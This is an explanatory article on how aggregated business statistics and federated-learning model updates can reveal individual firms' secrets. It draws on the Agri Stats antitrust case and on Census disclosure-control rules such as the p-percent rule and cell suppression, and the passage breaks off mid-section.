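# What Aggregated Operational Statistics Reveal About the Firms That Supply Them

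## What firms share, who sees it, and what counts as a leak

Aggregated operational statistics each condense many business records into one figure, such as the number of deliveries a firm made in a month, the average wage it pays its machinists, or the value of the cloth it imported from China. Firms, called contributors, send these figures to an outside body, called the aggregator, which combines them with other firms' figures and shares the result. The arrangement is appealing because the raw records stay with the contributor. How much the result still reveals about one contributor depends on who reads it and what they already know.

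### Why firms send summaries

Some firms are required to share their data. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (Favato, Coutinho and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Brazilian company must file a declaration for every import, listing the goods, quantity, seller, price and date. The government compiles these declarations into trade statistics, which it uses to estimate GDP. Regulators also require activity reports, often as a condition of a licence.

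Other firms share data to get something in return. A benchmarking company collects costs, prices or wages from its clients and returns averages, quartiles and each client's rank, so a plant manager can see whether the plant costs more or less to run than others. Agri Stats built such a service for American meat processors. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang et al., 2023) lists product development and joint work on cybersecurity as other motives.

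Firms also work together to train machine learning models that spot rare events, because one firm usually has too few examples. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), uses the example of a group of banks that want to train a fraud detector together. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) considers mines, power plants and airlines whose equipment maker services the machines under long contracts and has to diagnose faults early. Contracts, regulation and competition often stop these sites from handing over raw sensor data. In both cases the contributors instead send model updates, which are changes to a shared model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) that each contributor computes on its own data.

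The usual method for this is federated learning. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe a cycle that runs as follows:

1. The aggregator sends every contributor a copy of the current model.
2. Each contributor trains its copy on its own records, which shifts the parameters so that the predictions fit those records better.
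3. Each contributor sends its update to the aggregator. The records do not move.
4. The aggregator averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model.
5. The aggregator sends out the new model, and the next round begins. The rounds go on until further training brings no improvement.

In the simplest version, which Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, set out, *n* contributors send updates ΔW₁ to ΔWₙ and the aggregator computes

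$$\Delta W_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta W_i .$$

If a parameter is 1.0 and three firms send updates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average update is 0.5 and the parameter's new value is 1.5. Many schemes weight each firm's update by the number of records the firm holds. The firm then has to disclose that number too, which may itself reveal something about its business.

### Three observers

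The aggregator sees each contribution separately before combining them, unless the group uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows it only the sum. Its position in the market matters. In the case Hernandez and her co-authors study, the aggregator is the equipment maker, which sells to the contributors and prices their service contracts. They assume an "honest-but-curious" aggregator, which follows the agreed procedure but may study whatever it receives. They also allow for an eavesdropper who intercepts updates in transit.

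Fellow contributors see the combined result, and each knows its own entry in it. The public sees only what the aggregator publishes.

A firm's fellow contributors are the best informed of the people who see only the combined result. The U.S. Census Bureau (1992) gives the example of a county, Tucker County, West Virginia, where only two businesses sell motor homes. Each can subtract its own sales from the published county total to get the other's exactly. With more firms in the total, subtraction gives an estimate, which can still be close. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the largest firm accounts for 50,000 and the next for 49,000. An outsider knows only that the largest firm's figure cannot exceed 100,000, which is twice the true figure. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 49,000 and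 get 51,000, which is 2 per cent too high.

In general, contributor *j* can subtract its own figure, *x*ⱼ, from the total, *X*, to get an upper bound on contributor *i*'s figure. The bound is too high by the sum of the remaining firms' contributions. This error is smallest, relative to the figure being estimated, when the second-largest firm, the leader's main competitor, estimates the leader's figure.

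Outsiders can sometimes work out a firm's figures from a published total, just as fellow contributors can. sdcTools describes a financial adviser who works for three of the four mining companies in a region and can subtract their figures from the total to find the fourth's. In another of its examples, ninety-nine of a hundred companies are on the stock market and must publish their figures, so anyone can work out the hundredth's. And where one company accounts for 99 per cent of a region's mining turnover, the regional total is a good estimate of that company's turnover for anyone who knows which company it is, as people in the trade usually do.

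### Isolating one firm by subtraction

Suppose nine haulage firms report their monthly trips to a trade association, which publishes a total of 4,300. A tenth firm joins, and the next total is 4,750. If the original nine made the same number of trips as before, the new firm made about 450. Subtracting one summary from another, or one's own figure from a total, to isolate a contributor's figure is called differencing.

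The estimate is accurate only if the other nine firms' combined trips stayed the same. If they had grown by 2 per cent that month, 86 of the extra trips would be theirs and the newcomer's true figure would be 364. Here too, any of the nine can make a better estimate than an outsider, because it knows how its own trips changed and can subtract that change first.

Publishing averages instead of totals changes little, because a reader who knows the number of members can multiply back to the totals. Here the average falls from 477.8 trips to 475 when membership grows from nine to ten. Even if the averages are rounded to whole trips, the totals come to 478 × 9 = 4,302 and 475 × 10 = 4,750, which gives an estimate of 448 trips for the new member.

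Subtracting one table from another can isolate a small group even when both tables cover the same month. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for British statisticians, warns about tables whose categories nearly match. If one table groups children aged 0 to 4 and another groups those aged 0 to 5, subtraction isolates the five-year-olds. Similarly, subtracting a table of firms with up to 49 employees from one of firms with up to 50 would isolate the firms with exactly 50, and there may be only one.

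Under the same guidance, a disclosure occurs when a person or organisation learns something new about another from released data. The haulage estimate is therefore a leak even though it is approximate. Many statistical agencies likewise protect business figures against close estimates as well as exact disclosure. A practical reason is that a company whose turnover is exposed may refuse the next survey or, if the survey is compulsory, fill it in wrongly.

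### Secrets about records and secrets about firms

A record-level secret is a fact about one entry in a contributor's data, such as one trip, one patient or one chemical compound. A firm-level secret is a fact about the contributor as a whole, such as its fleet size, prices, product mix or methods. Lin and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that shares performance traces from its computers but wants to hide what proportion of its servers are of each type. No single trace contains that proportion, so it could still be estimated from the shared data if the provider removed every identifier or deleted any one trace.

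Data-protection law mostly concerns individual records, because a record usually describes a person. Favato and colleagues observe that the newer statutes, like press and public attention, tend to focus on individuals. Older rules on official secrecy do protect firms. Brazilian tax law forbids government bodies to publish the values and volumes a company trades unless they protect its identity, and Britain's Statistics of Trade Act of 1947 requires any published statistic to draw on at least five returns. These rules govern official publications, so a private benchmarking service or a joint training project has to rely on contract and trade-secret law, and on whatever the method of aggregation conceals.

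Most privacy research grew out of concern for people, and its tools measure how much one individual's data could affect an output. A firm can fear a leak that harms no individual's privacy. Favato and colleagues describe a small importer that has found a good foreign supplier through its own research. A large competitor that learned the supplier's identity could offer the supplier an exclusive contract or buy all its capacity, and push the small firm out of the market.

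### Membership inference, property inference and reconstruction

Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in a contributor's data. An attacker typically runs the record through a trained model and looks for signs, such as unusually high confidence, that it was used in training. Wu and colleagues imagine an online retailer that tests its customers' records against a competitor's model to learn which of them shop at both. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) doubts that such attacks are much of a threat in practice. Unless the training data cover a whole population, he argues, the match may be a different person with the same characteristics. He also cites a review in which no attack was both reliable and practical to run against a model that was accurate and not overfitted (prone to memorising training examples). His doubts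 carry less weight when the record is a corporate customer with a unique order history.

Property inference means working out a general feature of a contributor's data set, such as its mix of categories. Hernandez and her co-authors worry that updates from an industrial site could show that it has unusually high failure rates. In a classifier with the usual loss function (cross-entropy), the last layer has one adjustable constant per category. The gradient of that constant, which determines how it is updated, equals the average probability that the model gives the category minus the category's actual share of the records. An untrained model with four fault types gives each about 25 per cent. If 70 per cent of a site's records are bearing faults, the gradient for that category is about 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45, and an aggregator that receives it can work out the 70 per cent.

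Later in training the average probability is no longer obvious, so the attacker needs examples to learn from. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes an aggregator that divides its own data set among imaginary contributors in many mixes, runs mock federated training on them, and trains a second model to estimate the mix from the last-layer gradients. Domingo-Ferrer regards property inference as a minor risk, since a general feature of a data set reveals little about any person in it. He makes an exception for federated learning where a contributor's data all concern one subject, as when a phone holds its owner's health readings. A firm in a joint training project fits this exception because its data describe the firm, so a feature of the data set is a feature of the business.

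Reconstruction means recovering the underlying records from summaries or model updates. Brazil's government used to publish import transactions without company names, along with a register of importers by city and monthly totals by city and by state. A city's transactions must add up to its published totals for the same goods and country of origin, give or take rounding and gaps in the data. Favato and colleagues used these constraints to match transactions to importers through integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method. On a modest personal computer, they linked 2,003 transactions, worth more than $137 million in total, to 348 companies. The attack needed both the totals and the list of transactions. The customs authority removed public access to one of its main databases in December 2021, after the researchers alerted it.

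Model updates can be just as revealing. CDEI describes experiments in which researchers recovered nearly perfect copies of training images from updates, and it distinguishes these attacks from attacks on the finished model. Fewer parties can attack the updates, because only the aggregator or an eavesdropper sees individual updates, while every contributor, and sometimes the public, has the finished model.

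### Differential privacy and its protected unit

The best-known formal limit on such inferences is differential privacy, a guarantee that an output changes little whether or not one protected unit is in the data. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that became final in 2025, define it for a randomised procedure *M*. For every pair of data sets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one protected unit, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

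$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S].$$

The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. At ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 11 per cent likelier with the unit in the data than without it, so a reader learns almost nothing about that unit from the result. At ε = 1, a result can be up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times, which by itself guarantees very little. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, though many real systems use values between 1 and 20. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because their epsilons add up, so a monthly benchmarking report that uses ε = 0.1 each time reaches a total of 1.2 after a year. A common variant adds a second number, δ (delta), which is a very small probability that the guarantee fails.

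A publisher meets the definition by adding random noise, scaled to the most that one unit could change the figure. With few contributors, that noise can be large enough to obscure the figure.

How much the guarantee protects then depends on the choice of unit. NIST's guidelines contrast a single event, such as one transaction, with all the data of one individual. Near and Darais give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 610 lattes or 611, but not whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those totals differ by many purchases.

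A firm that supplies most of the records in a total is in the same position as that customer. If ε is 0.1 per trip, and two accounts of a haulage firm's month differ by 600 trips, the combined bound is ε = 60, which is too weak to be useful. Hernandez and her co-authors list failure rates among the leaks they worry about, but their guarantee covers single records at each site, and a site's failure rate is a pattern across all of its records. The noise may still blur that pattern, but the guarantee puts no useful limit on what an observer can learn about it. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a histogram. If a firm adds noise with an average of zero to each bar, the noise largely cancels out, and a reader can still estimate the mean that the firm wanted to hide.

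The unit can instead be the whole contributor. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) treats two collections of data as neighbours if they differ in one site's entire data set. Each site first shrinks its update, if necessary, to a maximum size *C*, so replacing all of the site's data can move the update by at most 2*C*, the distance between two updates of full size that point in opposite directions. The noise has to be large enough to cover that distance. Lin and colleagues measure privacy differently, by the chance that an attacker guesses the firm's secret to within a set tolerance, and they protect the secret by rounding the properties of the data into coarse bins before release.

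Even when differential privacy protects a whole firm, it limits only what a reader learns because that firm took part. The reader can still draw conclusions about the firm from everybody else's data. If an industry report with added noise shows that running a lorry costs about the same across a region, a reader will guess that a haulier who never joined the survey pays roughly that too, and will often be right.

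## Agri Stats: how meat processors identified rivals in anonymised reports

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, collects data from competing meat processors and sells them comparisons of their costs, output and prices. It protected contributors mainly by leaving company names off the rows that described their plants, and it added no noise to the figures. In September 2023 the US government sued the company, and six states later joined the case, *United States v. Agri Stats*. The plaintiffs alleged that processors used the reports to raise prices and hold back production, and that many of them could tell which rival each row described. The parties agreed to settle in May 2026, before trial.

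The Federal Register (2026) published the complaint, the proposed judgment and the government's explanation of its terms. These documents are the fullest public description of the reports, but they come from one party to the case. Agri Stats has admitted no wrongdoing, and the court never tried the allegations.

### What processors sent and what came back

The government alleged that Agri Stats downloaded processors' general ledgers and internal reports directly instead of relying on surveys. When a firm subscribed, a specialist spent two or three weeks matching its accounts to Agri Stats' categories, after which transferring the data took little effort. A chicken processor's submissions covered the breeder chicks it placed on farms, its feed costs, wages and line speeds, and every sale it made, with the customer, product, quantity and price. Agri Stats audited the data and converted them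 to common measures so that processors could compare plants with different bookkeeping. Under a rule known as "give-to-get", a subscriber had to supply complete data for all its plants.

Nearly every large processor subscribed to Agri Stats. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) puts subscribers' share at over 95 per cent of US broiler chicken (chicken raised for meat) from 2007 to 2021. Subscribers also accounted for at least 84 per cent of pork slaughter capacity from 2012 to 2018 and over 80 per cent of turkey production from 2007 to 2018. This wide coverage makes it easier to identify a rival, because the rival's plants are almost certainly in the report.

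Agri Stats returned the results in "books" hundreds of pages long. One line of a weekly sales report covered chilled, marinated chicken drumsticks in jumbo tray packs. It showed a processor its own sales volume and average price alongside the industry's, and the price in the top quarter of the market. It also showed that the processor's price was the seventh highest among eight sellers, and how much revenue it had lost by charging less than the average.

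The books gave production and cost data in a separate row for each plant, with a line number in place of its name. They listed the participating companies and plants at the front. Data in the weekly reports were 6 to 13 days old, and data in the monthly reports were usually 30 to 60 days old.

### What Agri Stats answered

Agri Stats' *Answer and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiffs' Second Amended Complaint* (2024) contains few admissions. The company admitted that it sold benchmarking reports, that subscribers had to pay and contribute data, and that it audited the data. It said the audits kept the reports accurate and protected subscribers' confidentiality. It described its mission as improving each subscriber's profitability by showing where that subscriber could run more efficiently, and it denied promoting the profits of the industry as a whole or breaking the law. It pleaded that it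 lacked the knowledge to answer allegations about what processors did with the reports.

Government lawyers partly accepted the efficiency argument when they explained the settlement. They wrote that shared information can show less efficient firms how better ones work, but that firms have less reason to innovate if rivals can quickly copy them. In their 2025 brief, they argued that Agri Stats had offered no evidence of actual benefit to competition.

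Agri Stats asked the court to end the case without a trial. It argued that it had already stopped its pork and turkey reports and that there was no proof its chicken benchmarking had raised prices (Swine Web, *DOJ Pushes Forward in Agri Stats Antitrust Case*). According to the Justice Department, it also argued that any harm came from the sales reports alone. Judge John Tunheim refused the request in February 2026 because "numerous fact issues remain" (MLex, *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied*, 2026).

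### Putting names to the rows

Readers knew from the participant list which plants the anonymised rows could belong to. They first matched plants to rows by features that people in the trade would recognise, such as an unusual size of bird or a product that only one listed plant made. Each match left fewer candidates for the remaining rows.

A reader who identified a plant in one book could find it in others, because the same figure often appeared in several. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence and analysis testified that once he had identified a plant on the operations profit page, he could find its data in the other books by looking for the same number, since Agri Stats often printed figures to four decimal places.

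The decimal places made it easier to match a plant's figures across reports. If 100 plants had costs spread evenly between 20 and 40 cents a pound, a cost given to four decimal places of a dollar could take about 2,000 values, and the chance that any other plant shared a given plant's figure would be about 5 per cent. Rounded to the nearest cent, the cost could take only about 20 values, and about five other plants would share a given plant's figure. Real costs bunch together, which makes chance matches more likely, but a second figure common to both books would usually be enough to identify the plant.

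Rounding gives limited protection for the same reason. If two books have three rounded figures in common, and each varies independently across 20 possible values, there are 8,000 possible combinations, so a match on all three is close to unique.

The government alleged that more than a dozen processors identified rivals in this way, many of them routinely. Tyson held regular meetings to analyse pork data in which companies had been identified, and staff from several departments took part in what the company called the "naming process". An employee of the chicken company Mountaire considered identifying rivals part of her official duties. A Butterball employee claimed to be able to identify the companies in the turkey profit rankings "with 100% certainty". A Cargill spreadsheet from December 2015 tracked the prices of four named turkey rivals.

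The complaint presents only one of these accounts, the Tyson director's, as testimony. The Butterball remark was a boast, and the complaint includes no measure of how often firms identified rivals correctly. Still, the staff time firms spent identifying rivals is good evidence that they found the results useful.

Unlike the usual victims of a leak, the processors gave up some secrecy in exchange for a view of their rivals. At least one subscriber told Agri Stats that it would drop certain reports if they no longer listed the participants. When Seaboard left the pork reports for a time in 2017, a Smithfield vice president wrote to ask about its return. The supermarkets and restaurants that bought the meat could not buy the reports and, according to the government, paid higher prices because of the exchange. A safeguard that relies on contributors to guard their own data would have done little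 to protect these buyers.

Processors also learned about rivals from Agri Stats' staff. In 2016 an account manager told Cargill that its price for one type of ground turkey at the supermarket chain HEB was 24 cents above the other supplier's. Cargill knew its own price, so it could work out its rival's. No threshold for the printed reports would have prevented this, because Agri Stats held the customer, product and price of every sale.

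### Working out a rival's price from an average

When only two firms sell a product, either can subtract its own sales from the industry figures to find the other's average price as well as its volume. The government alleged that Agri Stats printed averages for products with as few as two sellers, the reader and one other. Suppose a processor sold 40,000 lb at $1.50 a pound, and the report shows industry sales of 100,000 lb at an average of $1.80. The industry's revenue was 100,000 × $1.80 = $180,000, and the processor's was 40,000 × $1.50 = $60,000. The rival therefore received $120,000 for the other 60,000 lb, or $2.00 a pound.

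In general, if the reader sold a volume *q* at price *p*, and the industry sold *Q* at an average of *P*, the rival's price is

$$p_{\text{rival}} = \frac{QP - qp}{Q - q}.$$

All four inputs appeared on the same line of the sales report. The rival's name was usually easy to find too, since anyone can see on a supermarket shelf who else makes the product.

Rounding the average adds little error here. If the $1.80 is correct to the nearest cent, the true average lies between $1.795 and $1.805, and the rival's price lies between about $1.99 and $2.01. This range widens as the rival's market share shrinks, reaching ten cents for a rival with a tenth of the market.

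With three sellers, the formula gives only the two rivals' combined average price, but the reader's rank narrows the range for each. If that average is $2.00 and the reader, at $1.50, ranks second of three, then one rival charged less than $1.50 and the other more than $2.00. Top-quartile prices can also reveal a single firm's price, because the top quarter of a four-seller market is one firm.

Processors could also use an average without identifying any particular rival. In January 2010 Tyson's prices for supermarket tray packs of chicken were 3.8 cents a pound below the national average, and managers told the sales force to close the gap. By May 2012 the company had raised its average tray-pack price by more than 20 per cent. A Tyson sales executive said he had never considered that competitors might respond by cutting prices to take its business.

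### Forecasting output from breeder chicks

Breeder chicks grow into the birds whose eggs hatch into broilers. They begin laying about six months after a company places them on a farm, so a company that plans to expand has to place more of them that far ahead. Agri Stats' monthly report gave the number of male and female breeder chicks for each plant, alongside the previous year's number. A reader who had worked out which rival a row described could see months in advance whether that rival meant to expand.

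Agri Stats wrote in its manual for chicken customers that the purpose of the data was to "help forecast Broilers & pounds produced for future months". Joe Sanderson, then chief executive of the chicken company Sanderson Farms, cited breeder placements in Agri Stats reports when he assured investors that his company would not increase production. In a 2009 call, he said it made no sense to expand when Agri Stats' information showed that nobody else was going to.

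Processors could use the reports to anticipate a glut without identifying their rivals, because the reports also included industry totals. In September 2014 an Agri Stats vice president told several chicken companies that breeder placements were growing too slowly to cause a surplus before the second half of 2015.

Processors could also calculate output totals missing from the reports by multiplying the figures they contained. The pork reports showed how many pigs a plant killed per operating hour, how many shifts it ran, how many hours a week each shift worked and what the live pigs weighed. A plant that kills 1,000 pigs an hour and runs two shifts, each working 40 hours a week, handles 80,000 pigs a week. At 280 lb each, that is 22.4 million lb of live weight.

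### The evidence on prices

Marc Rysman, the plaintiffs' economic expert, tested for harm in two ways. For chicken, he used the sales reports' ranking of products by "economic impact", a measure of the revenue at stake when a processor's price differs from the average. He tracked the prices of the top ten and bottom ten products in the ranking for one and two months after the processor received the report. In a competitive market, other things being equal, high prices should fall about as often as low prices rise. Rysman found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the report showed as low as to cut one it showed as high.

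Generally rising prices would also produce more increases than cuts, so the result depends on how well his regression allowed for them. But it is consistent with testimony from executives at Smithfield and Tyson, who said they knew of no instance in which their companies had used the sales reports to lower a price.

His other test used the end of the pork and turkey reports in 2019. After allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent when processors stopped taking part, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent. Bacon prices rose by over 20 per cent after Agri Stats began a bacon report and fell by about 8.6 per cent after the report ended.

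The pork and turkey figures are the top of a range. Agri Stats stopped those reports because of private antitrust lawsuits, and companies being sued over prices may set prices more cautiously for that reason alone. The rise in bacon prices is harder to explain this way, because it followed the start of a report.

Neither test separates the effect of identifying rivals from the effect of averages and ranks. According to the government, the sales reports did the most harm, and these mostly compared a processor with averages of unnamed competitors. Better anonymity would therefore have dealt with only part of the problem.

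### The proposed judgment

The settlement bans Agri Stats' sales reports and restricts the rest. Agri Stats may no longer publish participant lists, ranks or the number of contributors behind a figure. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office explained in *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (2026) that the purpose is to stop rivals from seeing exactly how they compare. Agri Stats must remove nearly all plant and company rows, leaving sums, averages and quartile averages. A processor can still see its own figures and the quartile it falls in. Agri Stats must also sell most of its reports to anyone in the United States, including the supermarkets and restaurants it used to turn away.

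An older American rule helps explain the thresholds. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, described a "safety zone" in their policy statements on health care. They would not normally challenge hospitals or doctors who exchanged price or wage data through a survey that met certain conditions. Lawyers in other industries also treated those conditions as a safe harbour. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the Commission followed in July.

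| | Safety zone (1996–2023) | Agri Stats judgment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms behind each figure | At least five | At least three |
| Largest firm's share | No more than 25 per cent of the figure | No more than 70 per cent of the data in the report |
| Quartile averages | No separate rule | At least three plants in each quartile |
| Age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions |
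| Prices | Allowed, within the other limits | Sales reports banned |

The safety zone made subtraction almost useless. If no firm has more than 25 per cent of a total, a reader who subtracts its own figure is left with at least three times a rival's true figure, because at least half the total belongs to firms other than the two of them. Agri Stats' weekly averages for two sellers fell far outside those limits. The judgment's limits for cost and production data are looser than the safety zone's, and a 70 per cent share allows much closer estimates. Statistical offices measure how close such estimates can get with a test called the p-percent rule.

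The judgment also has gaps. Its rules on three firms, 70 per cent and quartiles apply only to reports that cover at least half of US sales in their segment. A report with narrower coverage could still contain an average of two firms' costs, and either firm could use its own costs to work out the other's. The quartile rule counts plants instead of companies, so all three plants in a quartile could belong to one processor.

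The age limits apply more widely. Agri Stats cannot publish February's data before 1 April, when they are between 32 and 59 days old. Data on breeder chick placements must be at least 90 days old. Since the birds take about six months to start laying, a 90-day-old figure still gives processors about three months' notice of the first eggs, and longer for the meat. The total can still help processors forecast the industry's output, although they can no longer see which plant is expanding.

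Under the judgment, reports on feed recipes may still include some anonymised plant data, but not fields such as bird weight, age, mortality and hatching rates. Each processor may decide whether Agri Stats can include its data. Agri Stats may forbid its customers to identify contributors, but the judgment does not require it to. It must forbid its own staff to help customers do so, and must stop employees who move to a processor from taking other firms' data with them.

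Express Markets Inc. (EMI), an Agri Stats subsidiary, may continue to publish chicken prices. The Justice Department justified the exemption by saying that EMI's reports are less detailed and available to everyone. If EMI adds a product category, it must show that at least five processors make the product and that none has more than half of US sales. Three meat buyers must also have asked for it.

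### Approval and criticism

Under the Tunney Act, which governs federal antitrust settlements, the court must find the judgment to be in the public interest before entering it. The public had 60 days to comment after the judgment was published in June 2026. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have entered it, and the government does not appear to have published the comments or its reply. An interim order of 18 May already requires Agri Stats to follow the terms. Once entered, the judgment will last ten years, or seven if the government and the states agree to end it early. A monitor paid by Agri Stats will check its reports and customer contracts for up to seven years.

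Private lawsuits have continued alongside the government's. Agri Stats agreed to settle three class actions over its chicken, pork and turkey reports, according to Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*. In August 2026 chicken consumers sought final approval of one of these settlements. Its terms include removing competitor-specific prices and ending some sales reports and market forecasts (Martin, 2026, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*).

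In October 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed some turkey buyers' claims against Tyson and another company to go to trial and ruled for other defendants (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*). In November a judge approved settlements of about $90 million in litigation involving six turkey producers (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026).

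The advocacy group Economic Liberties condemned the government's settlement, objecting that Agri Stats can still issue sales reports and show processors how they compare with competitors on key measures. The first objection is too broad, because the judgment ends Agri Stats' sales reports and leaves only EMI's price reports and some profit calculations that draw on sales data. The second is right, since each processor can still see its quartile.

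The group also complains that consultants can keep meeting competing processors, restrained only by an unenforceable promise not to advise on prices. But the judgment bars Agri Stats from discussing non-public sales data and cuts off its account managers' access to it, and a court could punish a breach as contempt. Enforcement would still depend on the monitor finding out what consultants told customers in private meetings.

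## County Business Patterns: how statistical offices hide single firms in published totals

Statistical offices also publish totals compiled from competing firms, and the law usually forbids them to reveal any one firm's figures. County Business Patterns is the US Census Bureau's yearly count of establishments, employees and payroll by industry and area. An establishment is a single site, such as a shop, factory or hospital. According to *County Business Patterns Methodology*, the series covers more than eight million establishments, and the law bars the Bureau from publishing anything that would disclose an individual employer's operations. The Bureau relied on withholding figures until 2007, when it began adding random noise. In June 2026 its parent department banned the practice of adding noise.

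### Few firms in a cell, and one that dominates

A cell is one entry in a table, such as the number of sawmill workers in one county. With about 3,100 counties and nearly 1,000 industries, County Business Patterns has some three million possible cells. It covers eight million establishments, an average of fewer than three per cell.

Differences in size make the problem worse because one large employer can account for more of a cell's total than all the others combined. By contrast, each person adds only one to a count of people, so nobody stands out in a cell of twenty. Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, note that one large retailer or hospital commonly accounts for most of the jobs in a rural area. The published total then nearly reveals that employer's own figure.

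### Three tests for a risky cell

Before publishing a total, an office checks whether a reader could work out one firm's part of it. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of guidance for US federal agencies, describes the usual tests. Let *x*₁ to *xₙ* be the firms' figures, from largest to smallest, and *T* their total.

Under the minimum-count rule, the office withholds the total if fewer than *m* firms contribute:

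$$N < m .$$

The minimum is normally at least three, since two firms can find each other's figures by subtraction.

Under the dominance rule, or (*n*, *k*) rule, the office withholds the total if the *n* largest firms supply more than *k* per cent of it:

$$x_1 + \dots + x_n > \frac{k}{100}\,T .$$

The p-percent rule deals directly with the closest estimate a competitor can make, which is the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest. Its error is the sum of the smaller firms' figures, and the office withholds the total if that sum is less than *p* per cent of the largest firm's figure:

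$$\sum_{i=3}^{N} x_i < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1 .$$

A total that passes this test protects the smaller firms as well.

Suppose three sawmills in a county employ 70, 29 and 1 people. The second mill can subtract its own 29 from the published total of 100 and get 71, which is 1.4 per cent above the largest mill's true 70. With *p* set at 10, the firms other than these two would need at least 7 employees between them. The third mill has only one, so the office would withhold the total.

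Agri Stats could publish such a total, because the proposed judgment in the Federal Register requires only three processors, none with a share above 70 per cent. That limit applies to the report as a whole, so a single total within it could be more concentrated than that. The stricter test for new EMI price categories, which requires five processors and sets a 50 per cent limit, has the same weakness. If five firms have shares of 50, 48, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 per cent, the second firm can subtract its own share from the total and estimate the largest firm's share at 52, which is only 4 per cent too high.

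Both thresholds are inadequate because they limit the largest firm's share and ignore the second-largest's. A pair of dominance rules works better. *Methods for Tabular Data* shows that any total in which the largest firm has more than 90 per cent, or the top two together have more than 94.7 per cent, also fails the p-percent rule at *p* = 11.1. The sawmill total is well within the first limit but exceeds the second, because the top two mills have 99 per cent of the jobs.

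The p-percent rule assumes that firms know little about each other beforehand. Where they know more, offices can use a variant called the pq rule, in which *q* is how closely, in per cent, a firm can already estimate its rivals' figures. If the mills employ 70, 20 and 10 people, the second mill can subtract its own 20 from the total and estimate the largest at 80. That is 14 per cent too high, so the total passes at *p* = 10. If the second mill already knows the smallest mill's size to within 50 per cent, it can subtract that too, and its error falls to at most 5 employees, or 7 per cent, so the total fails. The pq rule is the more realistic test in meat processing, where firms know a lot about each other.

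### Why hiding one cell is not enough

Withholding a figure is called suppression, and it works only if readers cannot calculate the figure from the totals around it. In the table below, the three sawmills make up County A's timber cell. Letters mark the cells that the office ends up hiding, with their true values in brackets.

| Employees | Food | Timber | Metal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 40 | *w* (100) | *a* (60) | 200 |
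| County B | 70 | *b* (30) | *c* (50) | 150 |
| County C | 90 | 20 | 40 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 150 | 500 |

If the office hides only *w*, a reader can compute it from the row as 200 − 40 − 60 = 100. If the office also hides *a*, the reader can still compute *w* from its column as 150 − 30 − 20 = 100. Hiding *b* as well prevents that calculation, but the reader can then compute *b* from County B's row as 150 − 70 − 50 = 30 and use it to find *w*. The office must also hide *c* so that every affected row and column contains two unknowns. Statisticians call the three extra hidden cells secondary or complementary suppressions.

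A reader can still narrow *w* down. The published totals imply that *a* = 160 − *w*, *b* = 130 − *w* and *c* = *w* − 50. Employment cannot be negative, so *w* must lie between 50 and 130. Linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values a quantity can take under linear constraints, finds such ranges in tables with thousands of linked unknowns. Offices run it on their tables before release to check that the range around each hidden cell is wide enough.

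Suppression software commonly picks the set of extra cells with the smallest combined value, which hides the fewest jobs but tends to remove many small cells. It also protects one sensitive cell at a time, so it hides more than it needs to. A cell containing zero gives no protection, since adding it to the sensitive cell leaves the sum unchanged. Companies with several sites are harder to protect. The table above shows that County A's timber and metal cells add up to 160, and if the company with the largest sawmill also owns most of the metalworks, 160 is a good estimate of its workforce.

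An office can reveal a hidden total by publishing the safety margin it uses. Suppose it announces that *p* = 20 and hides just enough neighbouring cells to leave a margin of 20 per cent on either side of the total. A reader who finds by linear programming that the total lies between 80 and 120 can conclude that it is exactly 100. *Methods for Tabular Data* therefore advises that agencies may publish the rule but should keep the value of *p* secret.

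### Filling in the hidden cells

From 1975 to 2016, the US Census Bureau hid between 55 and 70 per cent of the most detailed county cells in County Business Patterns, depending on the year. Economists wanted those numbers to study regional economies, and Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, tried to fill them in. Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, formulated the task as one large linear program.

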